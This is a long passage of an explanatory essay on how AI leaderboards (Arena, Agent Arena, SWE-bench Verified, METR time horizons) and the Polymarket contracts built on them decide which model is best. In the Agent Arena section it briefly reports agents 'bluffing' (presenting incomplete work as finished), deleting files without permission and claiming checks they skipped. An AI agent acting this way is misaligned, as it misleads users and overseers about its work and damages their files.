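Under the old rule, Google and xAI would have shared first place. Under the new one, Google has it alone.

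Arena counts two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, even when their intervals don't. Google's interval lies wholly above Anthropic's, yet the two models count as tied because both spreads include second place. Both include it because xAI's model sits between the two. It could really be better than Google's, making Google second, or worse than Anthropic's, making Anthropic second, but not both.

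A raw rank also puts a single model first no matter how little data there is. On 21 December 2025, a Baidu model with 179 votes ranked first on a text board with only 52,096 votes in total, evidently a small subset of the full board. The model's rank spread was 1 to 38 (LMArena, *Text Arena*, 2025).

### Which votes count

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes they would have to delete to change the leader. Testing every subset of votes would take far too long, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes and refitted the scores to check the result. In a set of 57,477 human votes from Chatbot Arena, deleting two replaced GPT-4-0125-preview with GPT-4-1106-preview at the top. Deleting three changed which models were in the top five.

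Both deleted votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these affect a Bradley–Terry fit the most, because a vote moves a score in proportion to how far the result was from the prediction. A loss by a model with a 90% chance of winning has a weight of 0.9, compared with 0.5 for a loss in an even match.

The figure of two votes may mean less than it seems to, because the method looks for the worst possible deletion. Two votes deleted at random would almost never change the order. The top two models were also nearly tied, and both were previews of GPT-4 Turbo. In the same test on basketball, deleting 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team. Huang and colleagues found one sturdier AI ranking, MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. Changing its leader required deleting 92 of 3,355 votes. They suggest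 that the questions and the experts help, but they also find that sensitivity depends on the gap between scores.

Arena has to decide which votes to keep, and its ordinary filters remove thousands. Since July 2025 it has kept only a limited number of votes on the most frequently repeated prompts, which removes around 10% of all votes. It also removes conversations in which the user tries to find out a model's identity, which make up less than 4%. In September 2025 it began removing votes from people with statistically odd voting patterns. All three filters are reasonable, and so are slightly stricter or looser versions of them. When the leaders are as close as those two previews were, a filter can change which one ranks first by removing just a couple of votes.

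Arena changed the mix of votes again in May 2026. For two months it had been turning 10% of its direct-chat sessions, in which a user talks to a single model, into battles between two randomly chosen models, and on 12 May it began counting the votes from these battles. They come from longer and harder prompts, with more coding, and always express a preference for one answer. Arena found two new biases in them. Voters favored the model on the left, and a model had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena corrected for both by adding terms to the regression, as it does for style. It also said it would add votes from March to May gradually over the next month, so a model's score on 1 June could move because of votes that people had cast in March.

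On 12 July, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on the code, vision, document and search boards using only votes from 1 July onward. The model had joined the search board on 15 June and the other three on 10 June. The changelog entry has no explanation and does not list the text board. A bet on Fable 5's place on the code board would have been settled on different votes on 13 July than on 11 July, even if nobody had voted in between.

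### The contracts, clause by clause

Polymarket's contracts on the best AI model look alike but have different clauses. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?* reproduces the rules for the August 2025 contract, and a copy of Polymarket's *Best AI model on August 31?* gives the rules for a contract a year later.

| Clause | August 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What can win | A company | A single model |
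| Number used | Score | Rank |
| Style control | Off | Off |
| Time of reading | Noon Eastern, 31 August | Noon Eastern, 31 August |
| Ties | Alphabetical by company | Unrounded score, then alphabetical by model |
| Models not on the list | No clause | Count as "Other" |
| Arena offline at noon | First check after it returns | First check after it returns |
| Arena gone for good | Polymarket uses another source | "Other" wins |

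Whoever settles the bet reads the page at noon, but Arena may have last updated it hours or days earlier. On the overview from October 2025, the text board was eight hours old and the vision board ten days old. Arena also decides when a new model appears. Claude Opus 4.1 has 5 August 2025 in its full name, but Arena added it to the text board on 11 August, so a bet settled on 8 August would not have counted it.

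The 2025 contract used the score, while the 2026 contract used the rank. That change could have mattered a lot under shared ranks, because several models could have been first. With unique raw ranks it probably makes no difference, and the two tie-breaks that follow rank are there mainly in case Arena changes its ranking method again. The 2026 contract also ignores any model that Arena marks "AutoEval", even if it has a rank. The contract has no clause about the "preliminary" label, which Arena has used since September 2025 for models that it tested anonymously before release and that still need fresh votes.

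Asking which model will win, rather than which company, changes the question much more, though the headline "best AI model" fits both. At one point in August 2026, traders gave Claude Opus 5 a 53% chance of winning on its "high" setting and a 45% chance on "max". Another Claude model had most of the remaining probability. Traders were nearly certain that an Anthropic model would win, but almost evenly split on which entry.

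Accrue's *Which company's AI will first hit 1550 on Chatbot Arena in 2026?* uses a peak instead of a snapshot. It pays out on the first company to reach 1,550 points with style control off, regardless of what happens to the score later. It has the weakness of any peak, and its threshold also depends on where Arena anchors the scale, because the Bradley–Terry model fixes only the differences between scores. In the set-up that Huang and colleagues describe, Arena gives Mixtral 8x7B, an old open model, exactly 1,114 points, so a score of 1,550 means an expected win rate of about 92.5% against Mixtral.

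The default board's leader had 1,527 points on 22 November 2026. If Arena had reset Mixtral's anchor score to 1,140 that day, every score would have risen by 26 and the leader would have passed 1,550 without winning another vote. No rank would have changed, so the reset could have altered the outcome of a contract on scores but not of one on ranks. There is no reason to think Arena plans such a change.

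### Who led on 31 August 2025

OpenAI's GPT-5 joined the text board on 7 August 2025. *Worth Knowing*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, reported that its high-reasoning version took first place in every category. But in the bet on which company would have the top model on 31 August, OpenAI's contract settled as No and Google's as Yes, according to Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?*.

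The contract used the leaderboard with style control off, so the outcome might well have surprised someone who had followed only the default board, where it was on. That clause may seem to be why people who bet on OpenAI lost their money.

The Polymarket settlement doesn't show which company led the default board at noon on 31 August. If Polymarket applied its rules correctly, the settlement shows only that no company's model scored higher than Google's at that time with style control off. Google could even have been level with OpenAI, since it would have won the tie on alphabetical order.

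Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of September?* gives the rules for a contract with style control on, which Google also won. GPT-5 therefore lost its lead on the default board between early August and 30 September, or was at best tied with Google by then. If that happened after 31 August, the style-control clause reversed the verdict in the August market; otherwise it made no difference.

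The question can be answered from Arena's public dataset of leaderboard history, which has separate text tables for each setting. The publication dates matter as well as the scores, because the tables can lag behind the site. In *Text style control is out of sync*, the user andreferretti reported that a top-ten model was missing from the style-controlled table, and someone at Arena then updated it by hand. The reversal remains only a possibility until someone compares the two tables for 31 August.

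In October 2025, Polymarket ran two contracts that differed in little but style control, which allows a cleaner comparison. Google won the one with style control off, according to Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?*. The other had style control on, which is already listed as "default" in the rules given in Struct's *Will Microsoft have the top AI model on October 31*. Google had led the default board by five points two weeks earlier. It also won in December with style control on, according to Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?*. So the setting may well have made no difference that autumn, though it had moved other models by ten places or more the year before.

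### The case for an arbitrary tie rule

Alphabetical order is unrelated to how good an AI system is, so when the rule gives Google a win over xAI because G comes before X, the result isn't good evidence about their models. The bet can still be fair, because the rule always gives an answer without anyone having to exercise judgment.

Traders can read the tie-break rule in advance, and if they do, the price reflects it and neither side is cheated. If there is a 4% chance that Google and xAI tie for first, a contract that pays a dollar if Google wins is worth four cents more under the alphabetical rule than under a rule that favors xAI. A trader overpays for xAI if they pay a fair price for "highest score" without noticing that the score has to be highest outright.

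Ties are common enough to matter. Arena displays scores as whole numbers, and on 22 November 2026 three of the 14 neighboring pairs in the top 15 had the same displayed score. Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Meta's Muse Wonder, ranked third and fourth, both had 1,512 points. If they had instead tied exactly for first, Polymarket's 2025 rule would have paid out on Google. Kalshi's TOPMODEL rule would have favored the model with more votes, and its TOPAI rule would have counted neither as first.

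An alphabetical tiebreak depends on which name is used for each company. Polymarket's 2025 rules used the names listed in the contract. *Will SpaceXAI have the best AI model at the end of August*, from the market-tracking site Orrery, gives the company formerly listed as xAI the name SpaceXAI. Under the old 2025 rule, the new name would put the company ahead of Tencent in a tie, whereas "xAI" came after Tencent.

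Using unrounded scores, as Polymarket did in 2026, makes alphabetical order almost irrelevant. The decimals come from votes, but they are about as arbitrary as the alphabet for judging which model is better. A lead of 0.3 points corresponds to winning 50.04% of votes, and the confidence intervals on the December 2025 board were several points wide in each direction. The advantage of the decimals is that traders can't know them months ahead, so no company starts with a built-in edge.

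### What the price means

A price of 97 cents on a one-dollar contract means that traders put the chance of it paying out at about 97%. The price can be this high even when the leading model is only slightly ahead on Arena, because a small lead can be very likely to last until the contract settles. People easily misread the price as confidence that one model is much better than another.

On the October 2025 board, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rested on 54,137 votes and Claude Opus 4.1's on 21,340. Another 1,000 votes for each model would typically have moved the gap between them by about half a point (a rough estimate that ignores Arena's reweighting), so Gemini's five-point lead would almost certainly have survived. A well-informed trader could therefore have put Google's chance of staying ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 for another week at close to 100%, even though voters preferred Gemini's answers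 only 50.7% of the time. The main risks were a new model or a change to the rules.

Something similar happened at the end of that year. PolymarketScan's *Which company has best AI model end of 2025?* shows Google at 99.9%. On the default board of 5 December, Google led xAI by ten points, which corresponds to winning 51.4% of votes.

Large trading volumes don't make the price better evidence about the models either. Of the $31.1 million traded in the 2025 year-end contracts, $8.7 million was on Microsoft, which was priced at 0.1%. Microsoft also had the highest volume of any company in the October contract with style control off, at $1.1 million against Google's $417,000. I suspect many of these traders were betting against Microsoft to collect a small and nearly safe return. Whatever their reason, their trades didn't help show which of the leading models was better.

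The price is a useful forecast of whether Google will top this particular table on a particular day, and a better single number would be hard to find. It combines what traders know about upcoming releases, Arena's usual practices and the exact wording of the rules.

The table is a better guide than the contracts for someone choosing a model, because it shows margins, intervals and separate rankings for different kinds of work. Arena heads its text board "Which model is the best at everyday chat?", a much narrower question than the one in the contracts' titles. On 22 November 2026, Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth on that board, one point behind Claude Opus 4.6, which had been there since February. In June, a list of trades on Struct's *Will Google have the top AI model on August 31* showed Anthropic with an 86% chance of having the best model at the end of that month. A similar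 list on Struct showed one of the Opus 4.6 entries with a 100% chance of being "the best AI model on June 13", three days after Claude Fable 5 joined the text board.

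## Agent leaderboards: which tasks, attempts and errors count

Agents are harder than chatbots to compare by vote. A person can read two chatbot replies in a minute, but an agent may spend an hour installing software, searching files and rewriting code, most of which the user doesn't see. Arena therefore built a separate leaderboard, Agent Arena, which launched on 4 June 2026 and scores agents on what happens while people use them for their own work.

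### Agent Arena's five signals

An agent is a model plus a harness, and Agent Arena ranks the models that decide which tools to call. In one week, Arena counted 160,480 tasks, and the largest category was writing code, at 17.5%. Arena assigns models to sessions at random. This matters because people would otherwise give the hardest jobs to the models they trust most, and those models would look worse than they are. The first version of the leaderboard took five signals from each session:

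- Confirmed success is whether the user's last click on a task was "approve" or "disapprove".
- Praise vs. complaint counts a task as a success if the user's messages contain more praise than complaints.
- Steerability is whether the user accepts the agent's fix after correcting it.
- Bash recovery is how many more commands an agent needs after one fails on the command line (bash) before one works, with an extra penalty for giving up.
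- Tool hallucination is whether the agent tries to use a tool that doesn't exist.

Small rules in these definitions affect the scores. Only the last click counts, so an agent that annoys its user three times before getting approval earns the same credit as one that succeeds immediately. One compliment and one complaint together don't count as a success. Arena also found that agents sometimes present incomplete work as finished, which it calls bluffing, and users who are fooled might well click "approve".

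To turn a signal into a ranking, Arena compares each model with the average model. Let $\bar Y_s(m)$ be the mean outcome on signal $s$ in sessions with model $m$, and let $K$ be the number of models. Leaving aside the extra weight that Arena gives to recent sessions, the model's effect is

$$\bar Y_s(m) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar Y_s(k).$$

Arena averages these effects over the signals and calls the result "net improvement". The subtracted term is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect the ranking, but the averaging can. With five equally weighted signals, an agent that is 10 points ahead of a rival on one signal and 2 points behind on each of the other four is 0.4 points ahead overall.

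The leaders' scores have been so close that redefining one signal could easily change which entry ranks first. On 13 August, Arena (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5 on its "high" setting first with a net improvement of 12.19%, Claude Fable 5 second with 12.01%, and Claude Opus 5 on "max" third with 11.95%. If each signal counts for a fifth of the total, a gain of a little over 1.2 points on one signal, relative to the other two entries, would have put the third-placed entry first.

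### Recovering from errors and avoiding them

Arena redefined two of the signals that autumn. The old Steerability score measured only what happened after a user's correction. Arena explained on 30 September that this gave error-prone models extra chances to score, while a model whose work needed no correction received no credit. The new score covers every turn that Arena can judge, and it penalizes repeated corrections more than a single correction that the model resolves at once.

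On 12 October, Arena replaced Bash Recovery, which counted the turns an agent needed to recover from a failed command, with Bash Reliability, which counts failures per call. Such a change can reverse a verdict. For a simplified example that uses a repair rate instead of Arena's count of turns, suppose two agents each make 100 calls.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 20 | 4 | B |
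| Errors repaired | 16 | 2 | |
| Share of errors repaired | 80% | 50% | A |
| Errors left standing | 4 | 2 | B |

A wins only on the repair rate, and that is because it has so many errors to repair. An owner who cares about either the finished work or wasted calls would prefer B.

The choice is less obvious if A is better at repairing its errors. If A repaired 19 of its 20 errors, it would leave one unrepaired, and B would leave two. A user who only inspects the final result should then prefer A, but one who worries that a wrong command might delete a file should prefer B. Arena's new score favors B in both cases, because it gives no credit for repairing a mistake in a later call.

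The failure rate per call also depends on how an agent divides its work. An agent that makes four errors in 40 calls has a rate of 10%, but if it did the same job in 100 smaller calls with the same four errors, its rate would be 4%. Counting failures per task would avoid this, though it would penalize agents that happened to get longer tasks.

Recovery scores are easiest to compare when every agent faces the same errors. An evaluator can ensure this by causing the errors deliberately, for example by making a tool fail at a fixed point. In live sessions, agents mostly cause their own errors, so two agents' recovery scores are based on different sets of errors.

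Arena also replaced its rules for detecting bash failures with a language model that judges each call. The old rules flagged some calls that had worked, such as searches that found nothing, and missed some errors hidden inside a chain of commands. The false alarms may have helped some models under the old score, because the next successful command after an empty search would have looked like a quick recovery.

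"Many models have shifted," Arena wrote of the bash change, but the announcement gave no ranks from before or after. The live boards can't be used to work out the effect, because a later Arena table of the most cost-effective agents contains only models that had joined since August, and the underlying sessions had changed too. Arena promised to publish past scores recalculated under the new definitions. Comparing those with its public archive of old leaderboards would isolate the effect much better. Arena has confirmed that ranks changed, but a change of leader is only a possibility until someone makes that comparison.

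### The November index

Arena (2026) introduced a refreshed leaderboard, the Agent Arena Index, on 18 November. Four days later, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) listed four signals for coding work: Task Completion, Praise vs. Complaint, Steerability and Bash Reliability. Several models ranked differently on the whole index than on Task Completion alone.

| Model, all on "max" | Coding Index | Task Completion |
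|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,487 (1st) | 1,338 (2nd) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,380 (2nd) | 1,334 (3rd) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,329 (3rd) | 1,346 (1st) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1,313 (6th) | 1,277 (7th) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,279 (8th) | 1,298 (5th) |

Fable 5.2 led the index by 107 points, but on Task Completion it was 8 points behind Sonnet 5.5, a smaller model from the same company. Two OpenAI models also swapped places: for coding, GPT-6.2 Astra ranked above GPT-6 Astra on the index but below it on Task Completion. Gaps of 8 or 21 points may be partly noise, so neither reversal is strong evidence about the models. Task Completion sounds closer to what most buyers want, but the other signals cover things that also matter to them, such as not having to repeat an instruction.

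None of the four signals is designed to detect an agent that deletes files without permission or claims to have run checks that it skipped. Arena (2026) measured such failures in a separate Alignment Index in October, based on 90,000 sessions with 27 models. Grok 4.7 was among the highest scorers on that index but was not in the top 15 of the Coding Index six weeks later.

### The 23 missing tasks

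SWE-bench Verified is a more conventional test, with a fixed set of 500 tasks from 12 open-source software projects. In each task, an agent gets a real problem report and the project's code from that time, then edits the code. Tests hidden from the agent determine whether the edit works.

On 5 August 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 scored 74.5% on this benchmark. Two days later, OpenAI reported 74.9% for GPT-5, an apparent lead of 0.4 points. But Anthropic used all 500 tasks, while OpenAI used 477, leaving out 23 that it could not validate on its own infrastructure.

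GPT-5's score corresponds to about 357.3 solved tasks, and Claude's to 372.5. The verdict depends on what happens to the other 23.

| Treatment of the 23 tasks | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of GPT-5's score | 74.9% | 74.5% | GPT-5 by 0.4 |
| GPT-5 fails all of them | 71.5% | 74.5% | Claude by 3.0 |
| GPT-5 solves all of them | 76.1% | 74.5% | GPT-5 by 1.6 |

Counting the missing tasks as failures therefore reverses the verdict. OpenAI had published a score calculated this way a few months earlier for GPT-4.1, which fell from 54.6% to 52.1%. This method gives a useful lower bound for one model's score, but I would hesitate to rank two models by it, because it counts a problem with OpenAI's machines against GPT-5.

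A fairer rule would compare the models on the 477 tasks that both attempted. Anthropic could have applied it without rerunning anything, by removing the other 23 tasks from Claude's results. Claude would lead on the shared tasks if it had solved fewer than about 15 of those 23, and GPT-5 would lead if Claude had solved more. At its overall rate of 74.5%, Claude would have solved about 17, which would put GPT-5 ahead by roughly two tasks. This estimate assumes the 23 tasks were of ordinary difficulty, but tasks that cause trouble for a testing system may be unusually easy or hard.

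### One attempt, best of five, all five

Neither of those scores can come from a single run. One run on 500 tasks gives a multiple of 0.2%, which rules out 74.5%. On 477 tasks, solving 357 gives 74.8% and solving 358 gives 75.1%, so 74.9% is impossible too. Both companies presumably averaged several runs.

Averaging is one of three common ways to use repeated attempts. Another counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, and a third requires every attempt to succeed. For an agent that has a chance $p$ of solving a task on each of $k$ independent attempts, the three scores are

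$$p, \qquad 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad p^k.$$

Suppose a steady agent always solves the same 75 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 25, and an erratic agent has a 70% chance of solving each task.

| Rule | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average attempt | 75% | 70% |
| Best of five | 75% | 99.8% |
| All five succeed | 75% | 16.8% |

Best of five makes sense if the user can easily tell which attempt worked, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can check. It makes less sense for ordinary software repair, because the benchmark identifies the successful attempt using hidden tests that the user doesn't have. The third rule fits better for an agent that handles refunds, since each customer gets one attempt. Toloka, a company that sells data for training and testing AI, uses that rule with five attempts as the main score for customer-service agents.

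Coding leaderboards still usually report an average across attempts. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*, for example, averages three attempts per task. As a result, many published scores don't show how consistent an agent is, even when the evaluator collected that information. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* tries to provide it by scoring 15 agents on twelve measures, and finds that recent gains in capability have brought only small gains in reliability.

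That tracker's overall reliability score is the mean of its scores for consistency, predictability and robustness, according to Princeton's *Methodology*. Safety has a separate score because it is a different kind of quality. That's reasonable, but it means an agent can rank first on overall reliability with a poor safety score.

### Memory, time and money

An agent's score can depend on how powerful a computer the evaluator gives it. In early 2026, Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, with the same model and harness under six resource settings. The score was 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones, a bigger difference than the gap between many neighboring entries on a leaderboard.

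Part of the difference came from crashes. Under the strictest limits, 5.8% of attempts failed because of the infrastructure, compared with 0.5% without limits. Up to about three times the specified resources, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes and hardly changed the score. Beyond that, the agent began to succeed with methods that had been impossible, such as installing large packages or running tests that need a lot of memory. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by about 1.5 points.

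A memory limit can reverse a ranking because agents work differently. One that starts by installing a full set of data-analysis tools will do badly on a small machine, while one that writes a few lines of basic code will be almost unaffected. A tight limit rewards using few resources, while a loose one rewards making good use of what is available, and a buyer could reasonably want either.

Time limits work the same way. In Arena's November figures for coding, Fable 5.2 took a median of one hour per task and Opus 5.5 took 26.4 minutes. A half-hour limit would have cut off at least half of Fable's tasks, while at least half of Opus's would have finished. Fable might have adapted to a limit it knew about, but its 107-point lead would be in serious doubt.

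Even when every model gets the same limits, someone has to choose them. When Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular web framework, tested models on its own code, it used one frozen harness, three runs per task, and equal limits on steps and cost. This is fair in one sense, but an equal cost limit affects expensive models first. In the Arena data, Fable's median cost per task was $33.11, so most of its tasks would have exceeded a $10 limit. A typical task with GPT-6.1 Terra on "max" cost $1.65.

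In a September test of 21 combinations of models and harnesses, Arena found that the choice of harness could change the cost substantially even when success rates were similar. A ranking by cost per solved task may therefore be more sensitive to the harness than a ranking by tasks solved.

### Passing the tests and getting the code accepted

A software project's maintainers, who decide which changes go into the code, may reject a fix that passes the tests because it is hard to read, breaks something the tests don't cover, or ignores the project's conventions. In a study published in March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written changes. It concluded that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

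METR also had the maintainers review the original human fixes, all of which the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of them, so some rejections reflect changing standards or disagreement between reviewers. The estimate of one half accounts for this. Human contributors can normally respond to reviewers' comments, but the agents could not, and many of the rejected changes might have needed only one more round of work.

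Maintainer review can reverse a ranking based on tests only if agents differ in how much of their passing work is acceptable. If every agent lost half of its passes in review, the order would stay the same. Suppose instead that agent A passes the tests on 80% of tasks and maintainers would accept half of those changes, while agent B passes on 70% and they would accept 70% of those. B would then overtake A, with acceptable changes on 49% of tasks to A's 40%. Agents could plausibly differ this much, since a developer can train a model directly on whether tests pass, but training it on a maintainer's taste is harder.

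Benchmarks differ on whether code that works is enough to pass. FrontierCode 2.0, a private benchmark from the AI company Cognition, grades an agent on whether a maintainer would merge its change (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Ruby on Rails instead uses tests that check only how the code behaves, so a fix that ignores the framework's usual style counts as much as one that follows it. This avoids arguments about taste but gives full marks to some code that a Rails maintainer would probably send back.

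### How much of the winning score is luck

Even when everyone agrees on the tasks, the machine and the grading, the leader's score is likely to be too high, because the agent at the top of a table is usually lucky as well as good. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

Take two equally good agents that would each solve 79% of an endless supply of similar tasks. On a sample of 500, chance moves each score by about 1.8 points (one standard deviation, $\sigma$). If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two agents' errors, and the errors are roughly normal, the higher score exceeds the true value on average by

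$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\pi}},$$

which is about 1 point if the errors are independent. In practice they are correlated, because both agents face the same hard and easy tasks, and that makes the excess smaller. Having more contenders of similar strength makes it larger.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate this excess for a whole leaderboard without assuming that the agents are equally good or that their errors are independent. For SWE-bench Verified, their method works as follows:

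1. Draw 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and keep every agent's result on each one.
2. Rank all the agents on this smaller test.
3. Record how far the new winner's score on the smaller test exceeds its score on the full 500.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the excess.
5. Multiply by $\sqrt{268/500}$, about 0.73, because scores on 500 tasks are less noisy than scores on 268.

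They do the same for second place, third place and so on, so a correction belongs to a position in the table. The smaller sample may look wasteful, but it has a purpose. The gaps between close rivals on the full test are partly luck, and resampling all 500 tasks would treat them as more real than they are. With fewer tasks, the noise is large compared with these gaps, so rivals of similar ability change places as they would on a fresh test. (The formal proof assumes groups of exactly equal models with clear gaps between the groups, which is an idealization.)

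Xu and colleagues applied this to a late February 2026 snapshot of 173 entries, each a model in a particular harness. Two entries shared first place.

| Place | Entry | Score | Corrected score | 80% rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | live-SWE with Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 1 to 6 |
| 1–2 | Sonar with Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 1 to 6 |
| 3 | TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 78.2% | 1 to 7 |
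| 4 | live-SWE with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 76.7% | 2 to 13 |
| 5–7 | mini-SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 76.2% | 3 to 16 |

The correction reduces the leaders' margin over third place from 0.4 points, or two tasks, to 0.1. The rank intervals come from the same resamples, and an 80% interval leaves out the best and worst tenths of an entry's ranks. With ties split, the two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of resamples, and the third entry in 26.4%. For a bet on which entry would win on a new set of similar tasks, these three are therefore nearly level.

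The harness matters in this table as well. Both leaders use Claude Opus 4.5, but the same model solved 12 fewer tasks in a third harness, mini-SWE-agent. Doubao-Seed-Code, which ran in a fourth harness, solved two fewer tasks than the leaders and ten more than Claude in mini-SWE-agent. Which company appears to have the better coding model therefore depends on which Claude entry one picks. None of these comparisons isolates the models, because the harnesses also differ.

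Xu and colleagues also group entries into tiers. Working down from the top, they add an entry to the current tier if its interval and those of all existing members share at least one rank. Otherwise, the entry starts a new tier. The leading tier has 13 members, whose intervals all include sixth place. This rule is stricter than the overlap rule on Arena's text board, under which A can tie with B and B with C while A beats C. Tiers avoid this problem, but they draw a sharp boundary between neighbors that may be hard to tell apart.

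The leading tier has 13 members with 80% intervals, 15 with 90%, 24 with 95% and 29 with 99%. The choice of percentage is a convention, but an agent in twentieth place could be "statistically tied for the lead" with 95% intervals and not with 90%, which gives its developer an incentive to quote the 95% result.

The method held up reasonably well in two checks. First, Xu and colleagues split the tasks of 14 benchmarks in half, picked a winner on one half and rescored it on the other. The winner's score was off by an average of 2.38 points before correction and 0.73 after. Second, they simulated benchmarks in which they knew each model's true ability, and the correction reduced the average excess from 1.41 points to 0.21. The correction is still an estimate, and its size varies with the settings. In one set of robustness checks, the correction for first place on SWE-bench Verified was between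 1.12 and 1.20 points, compared with 0.90 in the main analysis.

The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. Seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.90-point correction, so most of the individual record announcements were poor evidence that the new leader was better than the one before. Those seven records weren't necessarily false, because the correction comes from the 2026 table and a new leader can be better even if the evidence is weak. The total rise over the year was also far larger than luck could explain.

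The leaders did solve 396 of the 500 tasks, so a bet on the highest score in the table needs no correction. The correction matters to someone who treats the 500 tasks as a sample of the work they want done. The true uncertainty is larger, because the correction covers only luck in the choice of tasks, and not luck from one run to the next, differences between machines, or models that have already seen the answers.

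### What has replaced SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same. It had audited 138 tasks that its models often failed and found faulty tests in more than half of them. It had also found signs that leading models had seen some of the solutions during training. But the benchmark's maintainers ran a batch of current models through one common harness that same month. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed this because AI companies usually report their own results. Researchers also still find the benchmark useful because it has public task-by-task results, which studies like *SOTA or Luck?* depend on.

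It matters less in current rankings of the best models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* doesn't include it in its current or legacy tests. Since October 2026, the coding part of the firm's main index has consisted of FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench 4.0. The firm's separate index for coding agents combines versions of those two with SWE-Atlas-QnA, a set of technical questions about software.

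These replacements address some of the old problems. FrontierCode's tasks are private, which makes it harder for a model to learn the answers in advance, and its grading is closer to what a maintainer wants. But private tasks don't prevent the winner's curse, and the new sets are small. The coding-agent index uses 132 tasks from FrontierCode, 66 from Terminal-Bench and 124 from SWE-Atlas-QnA. The winner's excess is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so with equally close competitors it would be nearly twice as large on 132 tasks as on 500. Running each task three times reduces the luck in individual attempts but doesn't add tasks.

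Averaging the three sets recovers some of the lost precision, but it also requires choosing how to weight them, and Artificial Analysis weights them equally. If two agents tie on Terminal-Bench, the one that scores 6 points higher at answering questions about code therefore gets a higher average than the one that scores 5 points higher at writing it.

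## How long a task can AI complete: the choice of success rate

A score of 79% on SWE-bench Verified doesn't show how big a job an agent can take on, and it isn't directly comparable with 79% on another test. In March 2025, METR proposed measuring agents in human working time instead. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's *time horizon* as how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a given probability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of that spring, had a horizon of just under an hour at 50% success and about 15 minutes at 80%.

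METR's accompanying announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), explained that task length seemed a good measure because agents struggled more with stringing many steps together than with single steps. The measure also produced a very regular trend, with the best model's 50% horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019.

### From timed tasks to a curve

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how they become a horizon:

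1. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If it has no reliable times, it uses an estimate.
2. The model attempts each task six times, within limits on tokens and time, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's success from the logarithm of the human time.

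With $t$ for the human time, the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-b(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}.$$

The fit chooses two numbers for each model. One is $h$, the 50% horizon, and the other is $b$, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon at any other success rate $p$ is

$$t_p = h\cdot 2^{-\ln(p/(1-p))/b}.$$

At 50% the logarithm is zero, so $b$ drops out. At every other rate, the horizon depends on both numbers.

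A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. Agents also tend to succeed consistently on some tasks of a given length and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 models. If attempts were independent, a model's runs on a given task should all have agreed about 60% of the time, but they agreed 83% of the time. Retrying therefore helps much less than it would for the erratic agent in the previous section.

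### How the required success rate reorders models

Suppose model A has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a shallow curve ($b = 0.5$), while model B has a 50% horizon of 6 hours and a steeper curve ($b = 1$).

| Required success | Model A | Model B | Longer horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours | 6 hours | A |
| 80% | 1.2 hours | 2.3 hours | B |
| 99% | 49 seconds | 15 minutes | B |

The curves cross at tasks of 4.5 hours, where both models succeed 60% of the time, so B can complete longer tasks than A at any required success rate above 60%. Someone who has to rely on the result would want B, but A is the better choice for someone who wants occasional success on very long jobs and can easily spot a failed attempt.

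In the summer of 2025, the order of Grok 4 and o3 depended on the success rate chosen. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) collected METR's figures when GPT-5 came out. Grok 4 had held the record at a 50% success rate with 1 hour 50 minutes, ahead of o3 with 1 hour 32 minutes. But o3 and Claude Opus 4 had shared the record at 80% with 20 minutes, so Grok 4 must have been below them.

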